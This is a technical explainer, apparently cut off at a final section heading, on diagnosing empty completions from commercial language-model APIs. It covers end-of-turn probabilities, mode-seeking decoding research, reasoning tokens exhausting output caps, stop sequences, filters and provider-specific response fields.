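# Diagnosing empty completions from commercial language model APIs

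## What is an empty completion, and how does an API produce a response?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their language models through application programming interfaces (APIs). A program sends a request, usually a list of messages and some settings, and the company's servers return a structured record with the model's answer and some information about how the model produced it. Programmers call the generated text a completion. An empty completion is an API response that reports no error but contains no visible answer text, and the provider may well charge for it.

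Current models still return empty completions, at very different rates. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, reports 6 in 342 responses from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1 in 342 from DeepSeek V4 Flash. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a test of the mathematics behind wireless communication, reports empty bodies on 196 of 800 calls to a preview release of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Forms of an empty completion

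APIs return their records in JSON, a text format made of named fields, and the answer text can be missing from a record in several ways. Its field may hold an empty string, which is text of length zero, or null, the JSON value for "nothing here". OpenAI's *Chat* reference page defines the content of a message as "string or null", so both are allowed. The field itself may also be missing. Anthropic's API returns the answer as a list of content blocks, and that list can be empty. The text may also consist only of spaces or line breaks, which look blank to a reader but aren't caught by a check for zero length.

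These forms matter because programs handle them differently. A check for an empty string misses a null, and code that reads a missing field usually crashes. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, recorded some of the forms separately. The model Gemma 26B returned empty responses to two questions, while four other requests failed because the expected answer field was missing. Other code hides the difference, such as a sample function in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* that returns an empty string whenever it finds no text block, whatever the reason.

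Some responses contain no answer text by design. A model can call a tool, meaning it outputs a request for the caller's program to run a function such as a calculator. The API returns this request in its own field, and the text field can be null. OpenAI's format also has a separate field for a refusal written by the model. A researcher should check both fields before counting a response as empty.

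A failed request is different from an empty completion. Web services attach a numeric HTTP status code to every reply. A code of 200 means success, and codes in the 400s and 500s mean that the service could not process the request, for instance because the caller sent too many requests (429) or the server broke down (500). But the reply also has status 200 when one of Anthropic's safety classifiers (systems separate from the answering model that check prompts or outputs) blocks a request.

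A response that contains written text of any kind, even "not applicable" or a bare "yes" to a medical question, also falls outside the definition. Published work does not always follow this rule. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) uses "empty responses" for valid JSON with blank fields, although the model wrote the brackets and field names. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), a survey of the brands that models recommend, comes closer with "an empty body and no error flag". OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers, applies the narrowest rule in its billing. It waives its charge for a response with zero output tokens and a blank finish reason, or for one that ended in an error. A response that used 500 tokens on hidden reasoning and then showed nothing is an empty completion, but it would not qualify for the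 waiver.

### From messages to tokens

Most requests pass through the same stages, though services differ in detail and may run some steps in another order or at the same time. The first stage is formatting, in which the service combines the list of messages into the single continuous sequence that the model takes as input. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method, a chat template. The template labels each message with a role (system for the operator's instructions, user for the person's messages, assistant for the model's) and surrounds it with special tokens, which are reserved for marking structure and do not appear as text. It then opens a new assistant message and leaves it blank. The model continues from that point until it generates its end-of-turn token, a special token that marks the end of the answer.

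Every chat request begins with an empty answer for the model to fill in. If the conversation so far looks complete, the model may add no text. Anthropic documents empty responses of two or three tokens that arise this way, particularly after tool results.

Tokenization splits the formatted text into tokens, the units the model processes. A token is usually a word, part of a word or a few bytes, and English tokens average about four characters, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. In an example from the AI infrastructure company Modular, GPT-5's tokenizer splits "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." into ten tokens, each with its own number. The word "quick" and the space before it together form token 4853. This stage can't lose an answer because the model hasn't generated one yet, but an unusual token can enter the prompt here and disrupt what the model does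 next.

A safety classifier may also inspect the prompt before the model writes anything. If the classifier blocks the prompt, the model generates nothing. Google's API calls each generated answer a candidate, and Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* explains that when a prompt is blocked, the response contains no candidates and reports the block in a separate field. A program that goes straight to the answer text will find none.

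### Generation, one token at a time

The model now computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The server turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The standard formula for the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the token's score and $T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading tokens. At zero the formula no longer works, since it would divide by zero, and the server simply takes the most probable token, as the model-hosting company Baseten describes.

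Like any other token, the end-of-turn token can be drawn at any position, including the first. Suppose that at temperature 1 it has a 10% chance of being drawn first and one other token has the remaining 90%. At temperature 2 its chance rises to 25%. At 0.5 it falls to about 1%, and at 0 the model always writes the other token. The same prompt can therefore produce an answer on one call and a blank on the next with no fault in the service. Fixing the settings does not remove all variation. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* offers a seed, a number meant to make the random draws repeatable, but does not guarantee identical results.

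Many current models also generate reasoning tokens before or between parts of the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. OpenAI does not show these tokens, but it bills them as output. Other services return the reasoning in a separate field and put only the final answer in the content field, as Together AI's *Reasoning* describes. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models separate the two with a message format that has named channels. The package that implements this format lists the channels as analysis, commentary and final. Visible answer text begins only when the model reaches the final channel, so if generation ends before then, the response can contain many tokens but no answer.

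After each token, the server checks whether to stop generating. It usually stops when the model produces an end-of-turn token, which differs between model families. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), a paper on training one model from another, therefore had to collect each model's end tokens from both its tokenizer and its generation settings. The server also stops at the output cap, the caller's limit on generated tokens. In OpenAI's API, the cap covers reasoning and visible text together, so the reasoning can use all of it, leaving none for visible text.

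Callers can also specify a stop sequence, a string at which generation should end. Both OpenAI and vLLM, an open-source program for running models on a server, leave the stop sequence out of the returned text, so if a model begins its answer with that string, the caller receives an empty completion. vLLM also has a setting that blocks the end-of-turn token until the model has generated a chosen minimum number of tokens.

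### From tokens back to text

The caller may receive nothing even if the model has written a full answer. A classifier can check the output during or after generation and withhold it. Google Cloud warns that the content field is empty when a filter blocks a streamed answer (one sent piece by piece). In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, the gateway billed output tokens for text it never delivered, up to 300 on a single blank turn. A positive token count therefore doesn't show whether there was ever an answer to read.

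The server then converts the token numbers back into text, normally dropping special tokens, as vLLM does by default. If the model generated only its end-of-turn token, the usage record (the token counts returned with the response) may show a small number of tokens even though the text is empty. Some tokens have no text to convert; OpenAI's format for reporting token probabilities allows for tokens with no byte representation.

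The server then finds the boundaries between the reasoning, tool calls and answer, and puts each in its own field. vLLM's code for gpt-oss looks for two separate pieces of the marker that ends the reasoning, because the model can insert other special tokens between them. If such code misses a boundary, a complete answer can end up in the reasoning field, leaving the answer field blank. Reasoning can also end up in the answer field, which is easier to notice. In *JHealthBench-L*, one model ran without this kind of parser, and its reasoning stayed in the answer text in 308 of 342 responses.

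Last, the response passes through the caller's side, where a gateway may convert it to a common format before a client library turns the JSON into objects and the researcher's own code reads them. Each of these can drop a field or read the wrong one. A broken connection can also cut a streamed response short, and the final piece with the token counts may then be lost too.

### Reading a response object

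The following invented response uses the layout of OpenAI's Chat Completions API, with a few fields left out.

```json
{
  "id": "example-001",
  "model": "example-model",
  "choices": [
    {
      "index": 0,
      "message": {
        "role": "assistant",
        "content": "",
        "refusal": null
      },
      "finish_reason": "length"
    }
  ],
  "usage": {
    "prompt_tokens": 42,
    "completion_tokens": 500,
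    "total_tokens": 542,
    "completion_tokens_details": {
      "reasoning_tokens": 500
    }
  }
}
```

The `id` identifies this response, which helps when a researcher asks the provider about it, and `model` gives the model that generated it. `choices` is a list because a caller can sometimes request several answers at once; `index` numbers them. Inside `message`, the `role` marks the text as the model's, `content` holds the visible answer (here an empty string), and `refusal` would hold the text of a refusal. The finish reason records why generation stopped, and `length` means the model reached the output cap. The `usage` record counts 42 input tokens and 500 output tokens. All 500 were reasoning tokens, so the model reached the cap before it started its answer.

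If the finish reason were `stop` and the output count were 2, with no reasoning tokens, the response would be consistent with the model ending its turn immediately. The `content` field would be the same.

Other providers return similar information under other names.

| | OpenAI Chat Completions | Anthropic Messages | Google GenerateContent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | `content` in `choices` | list of blocks in `content` | `content` in `candidates` |
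| Finish reason | `finish_reason` | `stop_reason` | `finishReason` |
| Input tokens | `prompt_tokens` | `input_tokens` | `promptTokenCount` |
| Output tokens | `completion_tokens` | `output_tokens` | `candidatesTokenCount` |
| Output cap | `max_completion_tokens` | `max_tokens` | `maxOutputTokens` |

Similar fields can have different meanings across providers. OpenAI includes reasoning in its output count. In one example from its guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. Google Cloud counts reasoning separately, as `thoughtsTokenCount`, and adds it to the total, so a response can have a low candidate count even when it used many reasoning tokens. Finish reasons also differ. OpenAI's `stop` covers both a natural ending and a stop sequence set by the caller, whereas Anthropic uses a different value for each.

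### Why the blank string cannot identify its cause

A completion can be empty because the model ended its turn immediately, used up its token allowance on hidden reasoning, triggered a filter, or encountered an unusual token, or because software lost the text in delivery. All of these can produce the same empty string, so the string alone is not enough to identify the cause.

Recent studies have traced empty completions to different causes. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026), 27 of 1,500 calls to the model MiniMax M2.5 came back empty because its reasoning repeated the same paragraph until it reached the provider's output limit. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found that one model returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions and attributed this to the prompt template. The empty turns in *DistressBench* carried a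 content-filter flag. *WirelessMathBench-XL* found that the finish reason was also blank, which distinguished these cases from responses that had reached the output limit and pointed to a problem in the API.

Without that evidence, the cause tends to remain a guess. *The LALA Benchmark* lists 22 blank final answers from one model and states that the cause cannot be determined from its records. A developer who posted *Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down* on OpenAI's forum lowered the model's reasoning effort and raised the output cap, suspecting that reasoning had been using up the available output. The fix is consistent with that explanation, but the developer still called it a working theory.

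*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* reports 136 empty answers from GPT-5.2 in its first round of queries. For the second round, in September 2026, the researchers also stored token counts and the duration of each call, but none of the 3,750 answers was empty, so they could not use this data to find the cause.

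## When does a model end its turn before writing anything?

A model returns an empty answer when the first token it generates for that answer is the end-of-turn token. This can happen by chance, because a model gives every token at least a tiny probability at every position, or because something in the conversation has made an immediate ending likely. Studies of translation systems and open-weight models have measured how likely an empty answer is to occur by chance. The best-documented case from a current commercial API involves Claude and tool results, and the layout of the conversation causes the empty answer.

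### The probability of a blank

A model implicitly gives a probability to every possible answer. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the tokens of an answer, where the last token, $y_n$, is the end-of-turn token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

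A blank answer consists only of the end-of-turn token, so its probability is $P(\text{end} \mid x)$. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its token probabilities, each below 1, so it falls with every added token. A long answer can therefore be less probable than a blank even when the model assigns a high probability to each of its tokens.

Suppose that each token of an answer has probability 0.95 and that the blank has probability 0.0001. The answer is less probable than the blank when

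$$0.95^n < 0.0001, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad n > \frac{\ln 0.0001}{\ln 0.95} \approx 179.6$$

So an empty completion is more probable than any such answer of 180 tokens or more, about the length of a long paragraph. It is nearly 500 times as probable as such an answer of 300 tokens.

Even so, if the server samples tokens according to their probabilities, this model returns a blank only about once in 10,000 calls. Each possible text may be very improbable, but there are so many that together they account for 99.99% of the probability. The mode, which is the single most probable output, may therefore well be empty even though almost every call returns text.

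*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) illustrates the same point with a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time. All heads is the most probable individual sequence, but 100 tosses produce it only about once in 38,000 attempts.

### Searching for the most probable output

The first clear measurement came from machine translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) measured how often translation software finds the translation to which its model assigns the highest probability. Such software usually uses beam search, which builds several translations in parallel and keeps only the most probable partial ones at each step. Beam search can miss the most probable translation, but checking every possibility is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than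 atoms in the observable universe.

Stahlberg and Byrne avoided this problem by using the fact that every added token lowers a translation's probability. They first ran beam search to get a complete translation and used its probability as a threshold. They then extended translations token by token, abandoning each one as soon as its probability fell below the threshold. Whenever they found a more probable complete translation, they raised the threshold to its probability. When the search ended, the most probable complete translation they had found had to be the mode.

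They applied this search to 2,169 English sentences and a model that translates into German. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, including almost all of those above 40 tokens. But ordinary decoding never returned a blank in the same test. Greedy decoding, the method that servers use at temperature 0, missed the most probable translation for 73.6% of sentences, and beam search with ten parallel translations missed it for 57.7%. These misses prevented empty outputs, and beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while exact search scored only 2.1.

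The empty translations were the extreme case of a general bias toward short output. When Stahlberg and Byrne excluded translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, the most probable remaining translation was often still much too short.

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) reduced the search's memory use enough to run it on larger language models. They gave the same 1,000 instructions to LLaMA-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and to two versions of LLaMA that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions (Alpaca) and hold conversations (Guanaco). They also tested a small GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned themselves to write the last sentence of a short story.

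| Model | Inputs with an empty mode | Typical probability of a blank | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, story endings | 28.7% | 0.0004 to 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 to 2,500 |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 0.00011 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Alpaca | 16% | 0.000018 | 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 0.0000025 | 1 in 400,000 |

The probabilities are geometric means, so a few prompts with much higher values would barely affect them. Still, they show that empty modes are a poor guide to the rate of blanks. The GPT-2 model was about four times as likely as LLaMA to produce a blank but had far fewer empty modes, most likely because its answers were only one sentence long, so their probabilities were products of fewer factors.

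Fine-tuning reduced both figures. Yoshida and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the data for Alpaca and Guanaco always contained full responses. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's most probable output was a tag containing the word "nooutput", which is text and so does not count as an empty completion.

### Why a blank keeps some probability

A model can give an empty output noticeable probability even if its training data contains no empty sentences. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, removed all pairs with an empty sentence from their English–German data before training. They then translated 200 test sentences in each direction with a very wide beam, keeping 512 candidates at each step, which brought the search closer than usual to the model's most probable output. From German to English, the model returned an empty output for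 52.5% of the sentences.

Label smoothing, a training method meant to keep models from becoming overconfident, is part of the explanation. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct token towards 1. Shi and colleagues used label smoothing to push it towards 0.9 instead and spread the remaining 0.1 over the rest of the vocabulary. The effect on one token is small, but it compounds over a sentence, as the table below shows for German-to-English translation. The table uses natural logarithms, so probabilities are combined by adding instead of multiplying, and values closer to zero mean higher probability.

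| | Without label smoothing | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average per token of the correct translation | −0.40 | −0.51 |
| Correct translation of 20 tokens | −8.0 | −10.2 |
| Blank | −8.94 | −9.41 |
| Length at which the blank overtakes | about 22 tokens | about 18 tokens |
| Blank translations with the wide beam | 43.0% | 52.5% |

Label smoothing makes a 20-token translation less probable than a blank, when it would otherwise be more probable. It slightly lowers the probability of the blank, but it lowers the probability of the correct translation more.

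Even without label smoothing, 43% of the translations were blank. Shi and colleagues suggest that the end token also contributes because it is the same for sentences of every length. A model has to make this token probable after 5 words in one sentence and after 50 in another, so it also gives the token some probability at the first position, where no training sentence ended. To test this, they replaced the single token with 512 different ones, so that a seven-token sentence could end only with the token for length seven. Blank translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%, and the typical probability of a blank fell from about 1 in 12,000 to about 1 in 20 trillion. Chat models also use the same end-of-turn token for short and long answers, so they could have the same problem, but Shi and colleagues tested only translation.

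Yoshida and colleagues argue that better training would not remove empty modes entirely, because training data contains noise. If a sentence has 20 equally common good translations, and the data sometimes contains one of 10 bad outputs instead, a perfectly trained model would still have a good translation as its mode unless bad outputs made up more than a third of the data. But if the task is to write the abstract of a scientific paper, and there are $2^{100}$ good abstracts, each is so improbable that a bad output becomes the mode even if only one example in a trillion is bad. A user who samples from this model would almost never see the bad output.

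Empty completions fit this argument well because there is only one empty string. Yoshida's later thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), works through a simple case with strings made of the letters a and b. There are $2^\ell$ strings of length $\ell$, and they share the probability of that length equally. For example, if a string is empty one time in 1,000 and has 20 letters otherwise, each of the roughly one million 20-letter strings has a probability of about one in a million. The empty string is then about 1,000 times as probable as any other single string, even though the string is not empty 99.9% of the time.

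If this explanation is right, empty modes should be more common for open-ended tasks than for tasks with one correct answer, and the evidence mostly supports this. In the experiments with LLaMA, most of the prompts with a non-empty mode were factual questions with a single answer. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammar correction, which has fewer acceptable outputs, using the same architecture for both and no label smoothing. Wider beams made the translations worse but did not harm the corrections. The grammar model's most probable output had an average probability of about 40%, so an empty output would typically need a very high probability to be the mode.

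### Why ordinary decoding rarely returns a blank

At temperature 0, a model ends its turn before writing anything only if the end-of-turn token is more probable than every other first token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which does not necessarily produce the mode, the most probable whole answer. Zenn and Geiping (2026) note in *When are likely answers right?* that low-temperature sampling also works token by token and so generally does not find the mode. In the worked example above, the first word of the answer has probability 0.95 and the end-of-turn token 0.0001, so greedy decoding picks the word even though the finished answer will be less probable than a blank.

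The chance that sampling returns a blank is the probability of drawing the end-of-turn token first. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 translations per sentence from models for six translation directions. On sentences held out from the training data, a blank appeared at least once for between 7.2% and 29.1% of inputs, depending on the direction, and those inputs produced only 1.2 blanks on average. These results are close to what the worked example predicts, where a blank with probability 0.0001 has about a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 draws.

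Common settings make it even rarer for a model to return a blank completion by chance. In the example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the rate from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 90 million. Many services also support top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 0.9. Here the most likely first word has a probability above 0.9 on its own, so the server could never draw the end-of-turn token. Beam search is riskier, as the 512-candidate experiment showed, but Aboulalaâ notes that conversational systems have largely abandoned it.

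The bias towards short output returns when researchers train a model to prefer its own most probable answers. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. By the end of training, it solved only 19.6% of the problems in a mathematics test. When they left the end token out of the probability calculation, so that stopping early brought no advantage, the model solved 60.0%.

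In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) trained models to favour probable answers without always choosing the most probable one, by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into overly short completions, while the chat version kept working and improved its mathematics score from 73.1% to 78.4%. Talwar and colleagues suggest that the chat version had already learned how long answers should be from its chat training. This agrees with the lower figures for Alpaca and Guanaco, and is a reason to expect that commercial chat models will rarely return blank completions by chance.

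Nobody can run this exact search through a commercial API, because it needs the probability of every possible token at every step. The measurements above come from much smaller and mostly older models, so their rates may not apply to current ones. Even so, they make chance a poor explanation for frequent blanks. If the same prompt returns 5 blanks in 100 calls, and the model really did end its turn immediately each time, the end-of-turn token has a probability of about 5%, which is 500 times the value in the worked example. Something in the prompt or the conversation has probably raised that probability.

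### Empty responses from Claude after tool results

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude sometimes returns a response with the stop reason `end_turn`, two or three output tokens and no content. Anthropic does not identify these tokens, but they may be the markers that close the turn. An empty response with hundreds of output tokens would need a different explanation, even if its stop reason was also normal.

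Empty responses typically follow a tool result, which Anthropic's format places inside a user message. Claude is supposed to read the result and continue its answer. In Anthropic's example, the user asks for the sum of 1234 and 5678, Claude calls a calculator, and the program returns 6912.

Claude can return an empty response when the program adds text, such as "Here's the result", after every tool result. Because the conversation then shows the user speaking after each tool result, the end-of-turn token becomes a likely first token, and Claude continues the pattern by ending its turn so the user can speak again. Anthropic recommends sending only the tool result.

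Claude can call a tool that runs on Anthropic's servers at the same time as one that runs on the caller's side. If the caller then adds text after its own tool's result while the server's tool is still pending, the API treats that text as the end of Claude's turn and the request fails with a 400 error. Adding text after a tool result can therefore cause either an error or an empty completion, depending on the conversation.

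Anthropic also names a simpler cause, which is sending Claude's completed response back without adding anything. The conversation then already ends with a finished answer, so there is nothing to continue. This mistake is easy to make because sending the response back unchanged is correct after a different stop reason, `pause_turn`. That value means Claude reached a step limit while still using server tools, so its turn is unfinished.

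If blanks persist after the caller has corrected the messages, Anthropic recommends adding a new user message such as "Please continue" as a last resort. It warns against simply retrying with the empty response. This advice makes sense if the conversation has made an immediate ending very probable, since another attempt would probably end the same way. If the blank was a chance event with a probability of 0.0001, a single retry would almost always fix it.

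Anthropic's sample code detects empty responses by checking for `end_turn` and an empty content list, so it would miss a response whose list contains a blank text block.

This explanation comes from Anthropic, which gives no rates or experiments to support it. A developer can easily test it by sending the same conversation many times with and without the extra text and comparing the number of empty responses. Anthropic's two causes concern only the structure of the messages. Other features of a conversation may also make an early ending likely, perhaps including prompts that ask a model to embody nothingness.

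### Stop sequences that match at the start

A stop sequence set by the caller can produce a very similar blank completion. Suppose a developer uses three hash signs as a stop sequence to prevent the model from adding sections after its answer. If the model opens its answer with a heading that starts with three hash signs, the server stops there, removes the stop sequence, and returns no text. If the model writes a line break before the heading, the caller receives only that line break.

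Yoshida and colleagues used almost the same stop sequence. Guanaco tended to finish an answer and then write the next message in the conversation, so the researchers treated a line break followed by three hash signs as a second end marker. An output that began with this marker would have counted as empty, even though the model had not generated its usual end token.

A blank caused by a stop sequence can have a very different probability from one that occurs by chance. A heading may be the most natural way to begin a long answer, as three backticks, which open a code block, may be for an answer that contains a program. If such an opening is the most probable one and also matches a stop sequence, the model will return a blank every time, or almost every time, at temperature 0. Raising the temperature might even help, because it makes other openings more likely. The output token count will usually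 be small, as with an immediate ending, because generation stops once the match is complete.

When a stop sequence causes an empty completion, Anthropic's API returns the stop reason `stop_sequence` and a field containing the matched sequence. OpenAI's API returns the finish reason `stop` whether the model ended its turn or produced a stop sequence. To tell the two apart, the developer can remove the stop sequences and send the request again, ideally several times. If the new output starts with one of the removed sequences, that sequence caused the empty completion.

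## How can a response use thousands of tokens and contain no text?

A model that reasons before it answers can reach the output cap while it is still reasoning. The server then stops it, and the caller pays for the reasoning but receives no text. This kind of empty response usually has a high token count and a finish reason indicating that the cap was reached, whereas a response that the model ends immediately uses only two or three tokens.

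### One cap for reasoning and answer

Besides reasoning and visible text, the cap in OpenAI's API covers the hidden tokens that format a response. Anthropic calls reasoning "thinking", and Anthropic's *Thinking* likewise counts it towards `max_tokens`, which it describes as a strict limit. If $M$ is the cap, $R$ the number of reasoning tokens and $F$ the number of formatting tokens, the room left for the answer is

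$$M - R - F$$

The answer usually comes after the reasoning, so it gets only the tokens left under the output cap. Developers can easily miss this because the cap used to limit only the length of the answer. OpenAI's Chat Completions API originally called the cap `max_tokens`, but reasoning models such as GPT-5.4 reject that name and require `max_completion_tokens`. Users on OpenAI's forum explain that the new name reflects a limit on spending rather than on the length of the answer.

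A developer posted a clear example from September 2025. Lifan, in *O4-mini returns empty response because reasoning token used all the completion token*, had set a cap of 3,072 tokens for OpenAI's o4-mini. The usage record listed 10,766 prompt tokens and 3,072 output tokens, of which 3,072 were reasoning tokens:

$$3{,}072 - 3{,}072 = 0 \text{ tokens for the answer}$$

$$10{,}766 + 3{,}072 = 13{,}838 \text{ tokens in total}$$

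The content was an empty string and the finish reason was `length`. The refusal field was empty too, and the record showed that no filter had blocked the prompt, so the token cap is the best explanation.

Lifan had already raised the cap from 2,048 and set the reasoning effort, which guides how much a model reasons, to low. Resending the request sometimes produced an answer.

### Why the same prompt can pass or fail

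The length of the reasoning varies from run to run, even for an identical prompt. Suppose that the cap is 3,072 tokens, the answer needs 500 and formatting needs none. Three runs could then end in three different ways:

| Reasoning the model needs | Room left for the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 tokens | 872 tokens | Full answer |
| 2,900 tokens | 172 tokens | Answer cut off after 172 tokens |
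| 3,400 tokens | 0 tokens | Blank, with 3,072 reasoning tokens |

The share of blank responses equals the share of runs whose reasoning needs at least as many tokens as the cap allows. If the cap is near the typical length of the reasoning, some runs will return an answer and others will return a blank.

*Responses API* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, reports how often GPT-5.2-Codex returned empty responses in a developer's test. The developer sent the same prompt, about a web security flaw, five times at each combination of token cap and reasoning effort.

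| Reasoning effort | Cap of 350 tokens | Cap of 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Medium | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| High | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Five trials are too few to show that the extra 50 tokens helped at low effort. If the true rate of blanks were 20% at both caps, there would be a 33% chance of seeing none in five runs. The effect of effort is much clearer, since across both caps all 10 high-effort runs were blank but only 2 of the 10 low-effort runs were. A difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such experiments.

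A short prompt can still lead to long reasoning. The same developer asked the model to run some unit tests but gave it no tools to run them. At high effort, all five responses were blank, even with a cap of 800 tokens.

Google's models show the same variation. In *API responsed with no "content" key*, Ganwumeng repeatedly sent the same prompt to a preview of Gemini 3 Pro with a cap of 2,000 tokens, and nearly 60% of the responses were blank. At that rate, if attempts are independent, three in a row would all fail about 22% of the time, and ten in a row about 0.6% of the time. But a user in *Gemini 2.5 Pro with empty response.text* reported that ten retries in a row with Gemini 2.5 Flash all returned the same blank response. That user's request probably had a much higher failure rate, so more retries were unlikely to help.

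### How OpenAI reports it

In OpenAI's newer Responses API, a response that reaches the cap has the status `incomplete`, and its `incomplete_details` field gives the reason `max_output_tokens`. OpenAI warns that this can happen before the model produces any visible text. The status alone doesn't identify the cause, because a response interrupted by a content filter is also `incomplete`, with a different reason.

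The Responses API returns its output as a list of items. In the trials with GPT-5.2-Codex, the blank responses contained reasoning items but no message item, so `output_text`, the usual shortcut for reading the answer, was empty. A program that reads only `output_text` will miss the rest of the response, which contains the explanation for the missing text.

OpenAI recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output, about eight times Lifan's cap, and adjusting the cap once the developer knows how much reasoning the prompts need. Raising the cap doesn't cost anything by itself, because callers pay only for the tokens a model generates (forum answer in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*).

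### How Google and Anthropic report it

Google's GenerateContent API normally returns the finish reason `MAX_TOKENS` when a response reaches its token cap. In *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a developer set a cap of 100 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used 99 tokens for thinking and returned an empty string. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did not reason first, used its 100 tokens to write the beginning of an answer.

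Much larger token allowances can also run out. In *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, NeonByteNomad posted a response from Gemini 2.5 Pro with 65,535 thinking tokens and no text. Google suggested limiting the model's thinking to 1,024 tokens, but notes that a model may exceed this target.

In 2025, a fault in Google's API made these empty responses harder to recognise. In *Gemini 2.5 API bug*, JensRoland describes sending the single word "could" to an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a cap of 411 tokens. The response had no candidate and no finish reason, and it listed one prompt token and one token in total, so even the reasoning was missing from the count. With a slightly higher cap, the model returned the first few tokens of an answer, so JensRoland suspected that reasoning had used up the allowance. Google later replied that the API now correctly returned `MAX_TOKENS`.

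In old Gemini 2.5 logs, a response that has no candidates and lacks the field that reports a blocked prompt might be one of these unreported cases.

The response format can also hide the reasoning. Ganwumeng's response used OpenAI's format, which Google supports for compatibility, and listed 260 prompt tokens, 0 completion tokens and 2,257 total tokens. The remaining 1,997 tokens, just under the cap of 2,000, were presumably thinking tokens, but a program that checked only the completion count would report that the model had generated nothing.

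When a response reaches its token limit, Anthropic's API returns the stop reason `max_tokens`. On newer models, the API returns thinking blocks with an empty text field by default. A response that reaches the limit during thinking can therefore contain a block but no answer, and a check for an empty content list would miss it. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, the usage record lists the number of thinking tokens separately. In its example, 312 of 348 output tokens are thinking, which leaves about 36 for everything else.

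The main signals are as follows.

| API | Sign that the cap ended the response | Reasoning count | Included in the output count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses | `incomplete`, with reason `max_output_tokens` | `reasoning_tokens` | Yes |
| OpenAI Chat Completions | `length` | `reasoning_tokens` | Yes |
| Anthropic Messages | `max_tokens` | `thinking_tokens` | Yes |
| Google GenerateContent | `MAX_TOKENS` | `thoughtsTokenCount` | No |

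Gemini 4 has an additional finish reason, `CONTINUATION`. According to Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, a single request can generate at most 65,536 tokens with streaming, or 32,768 without. If the caller sets a higher cap, the API stops at this limit and returns a token for resuming. A blank response with this finish reason would probably mean the model was still reasoning and could go on to write an answer. Google's library resumes automatically by default, but a program that calls the API directly must send the follow-up request itself.

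### When the context window is full

A response can also run out of space before it reaches the cap. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one request, including the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. If a model with a 200,000-token window receives a 190,000-token prompt, it can generate only 10,000 tokens, even with a cap of 25,000, and the reasoning may use them all.

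OpenAI's Responses API gives the same reason, `max_output_tokens`, whether the response reached the caller's cap or filled the context window. A caller can tell the two apart from the token counts. In the example, the response would stop at 10,000 output tokens, far below the cap, and the prompt and output tokens would add up to the size of the window.

Anthropic uses a different stop reason, `model_context_window_exceeded`, on Claude 4.5 and newer models. Older Claude models reject the request with an error if the prompt and the cap together exceed the window.

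Long conversations make empty responses more likely, partly because newer models can keep their earlier reasoning. GPT-5.6 and many recent Claude models do this by default, and the stored reasoning takes up space in the context window even if the user never sees it. So an agent might answer normally for many turns and then return an empty response, even though its latest instruction is short and its token cap hasn't changed.

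Raising the cap won't help when the context window is full. The caller has to free space instead. OpenAI suggests shortening the prompt, removing repeated context, or dividing a large input into smaller parts. On models that support it, the caller can also leave out reasoning from earlier turns.

### Did some of the blanks contain visible text?

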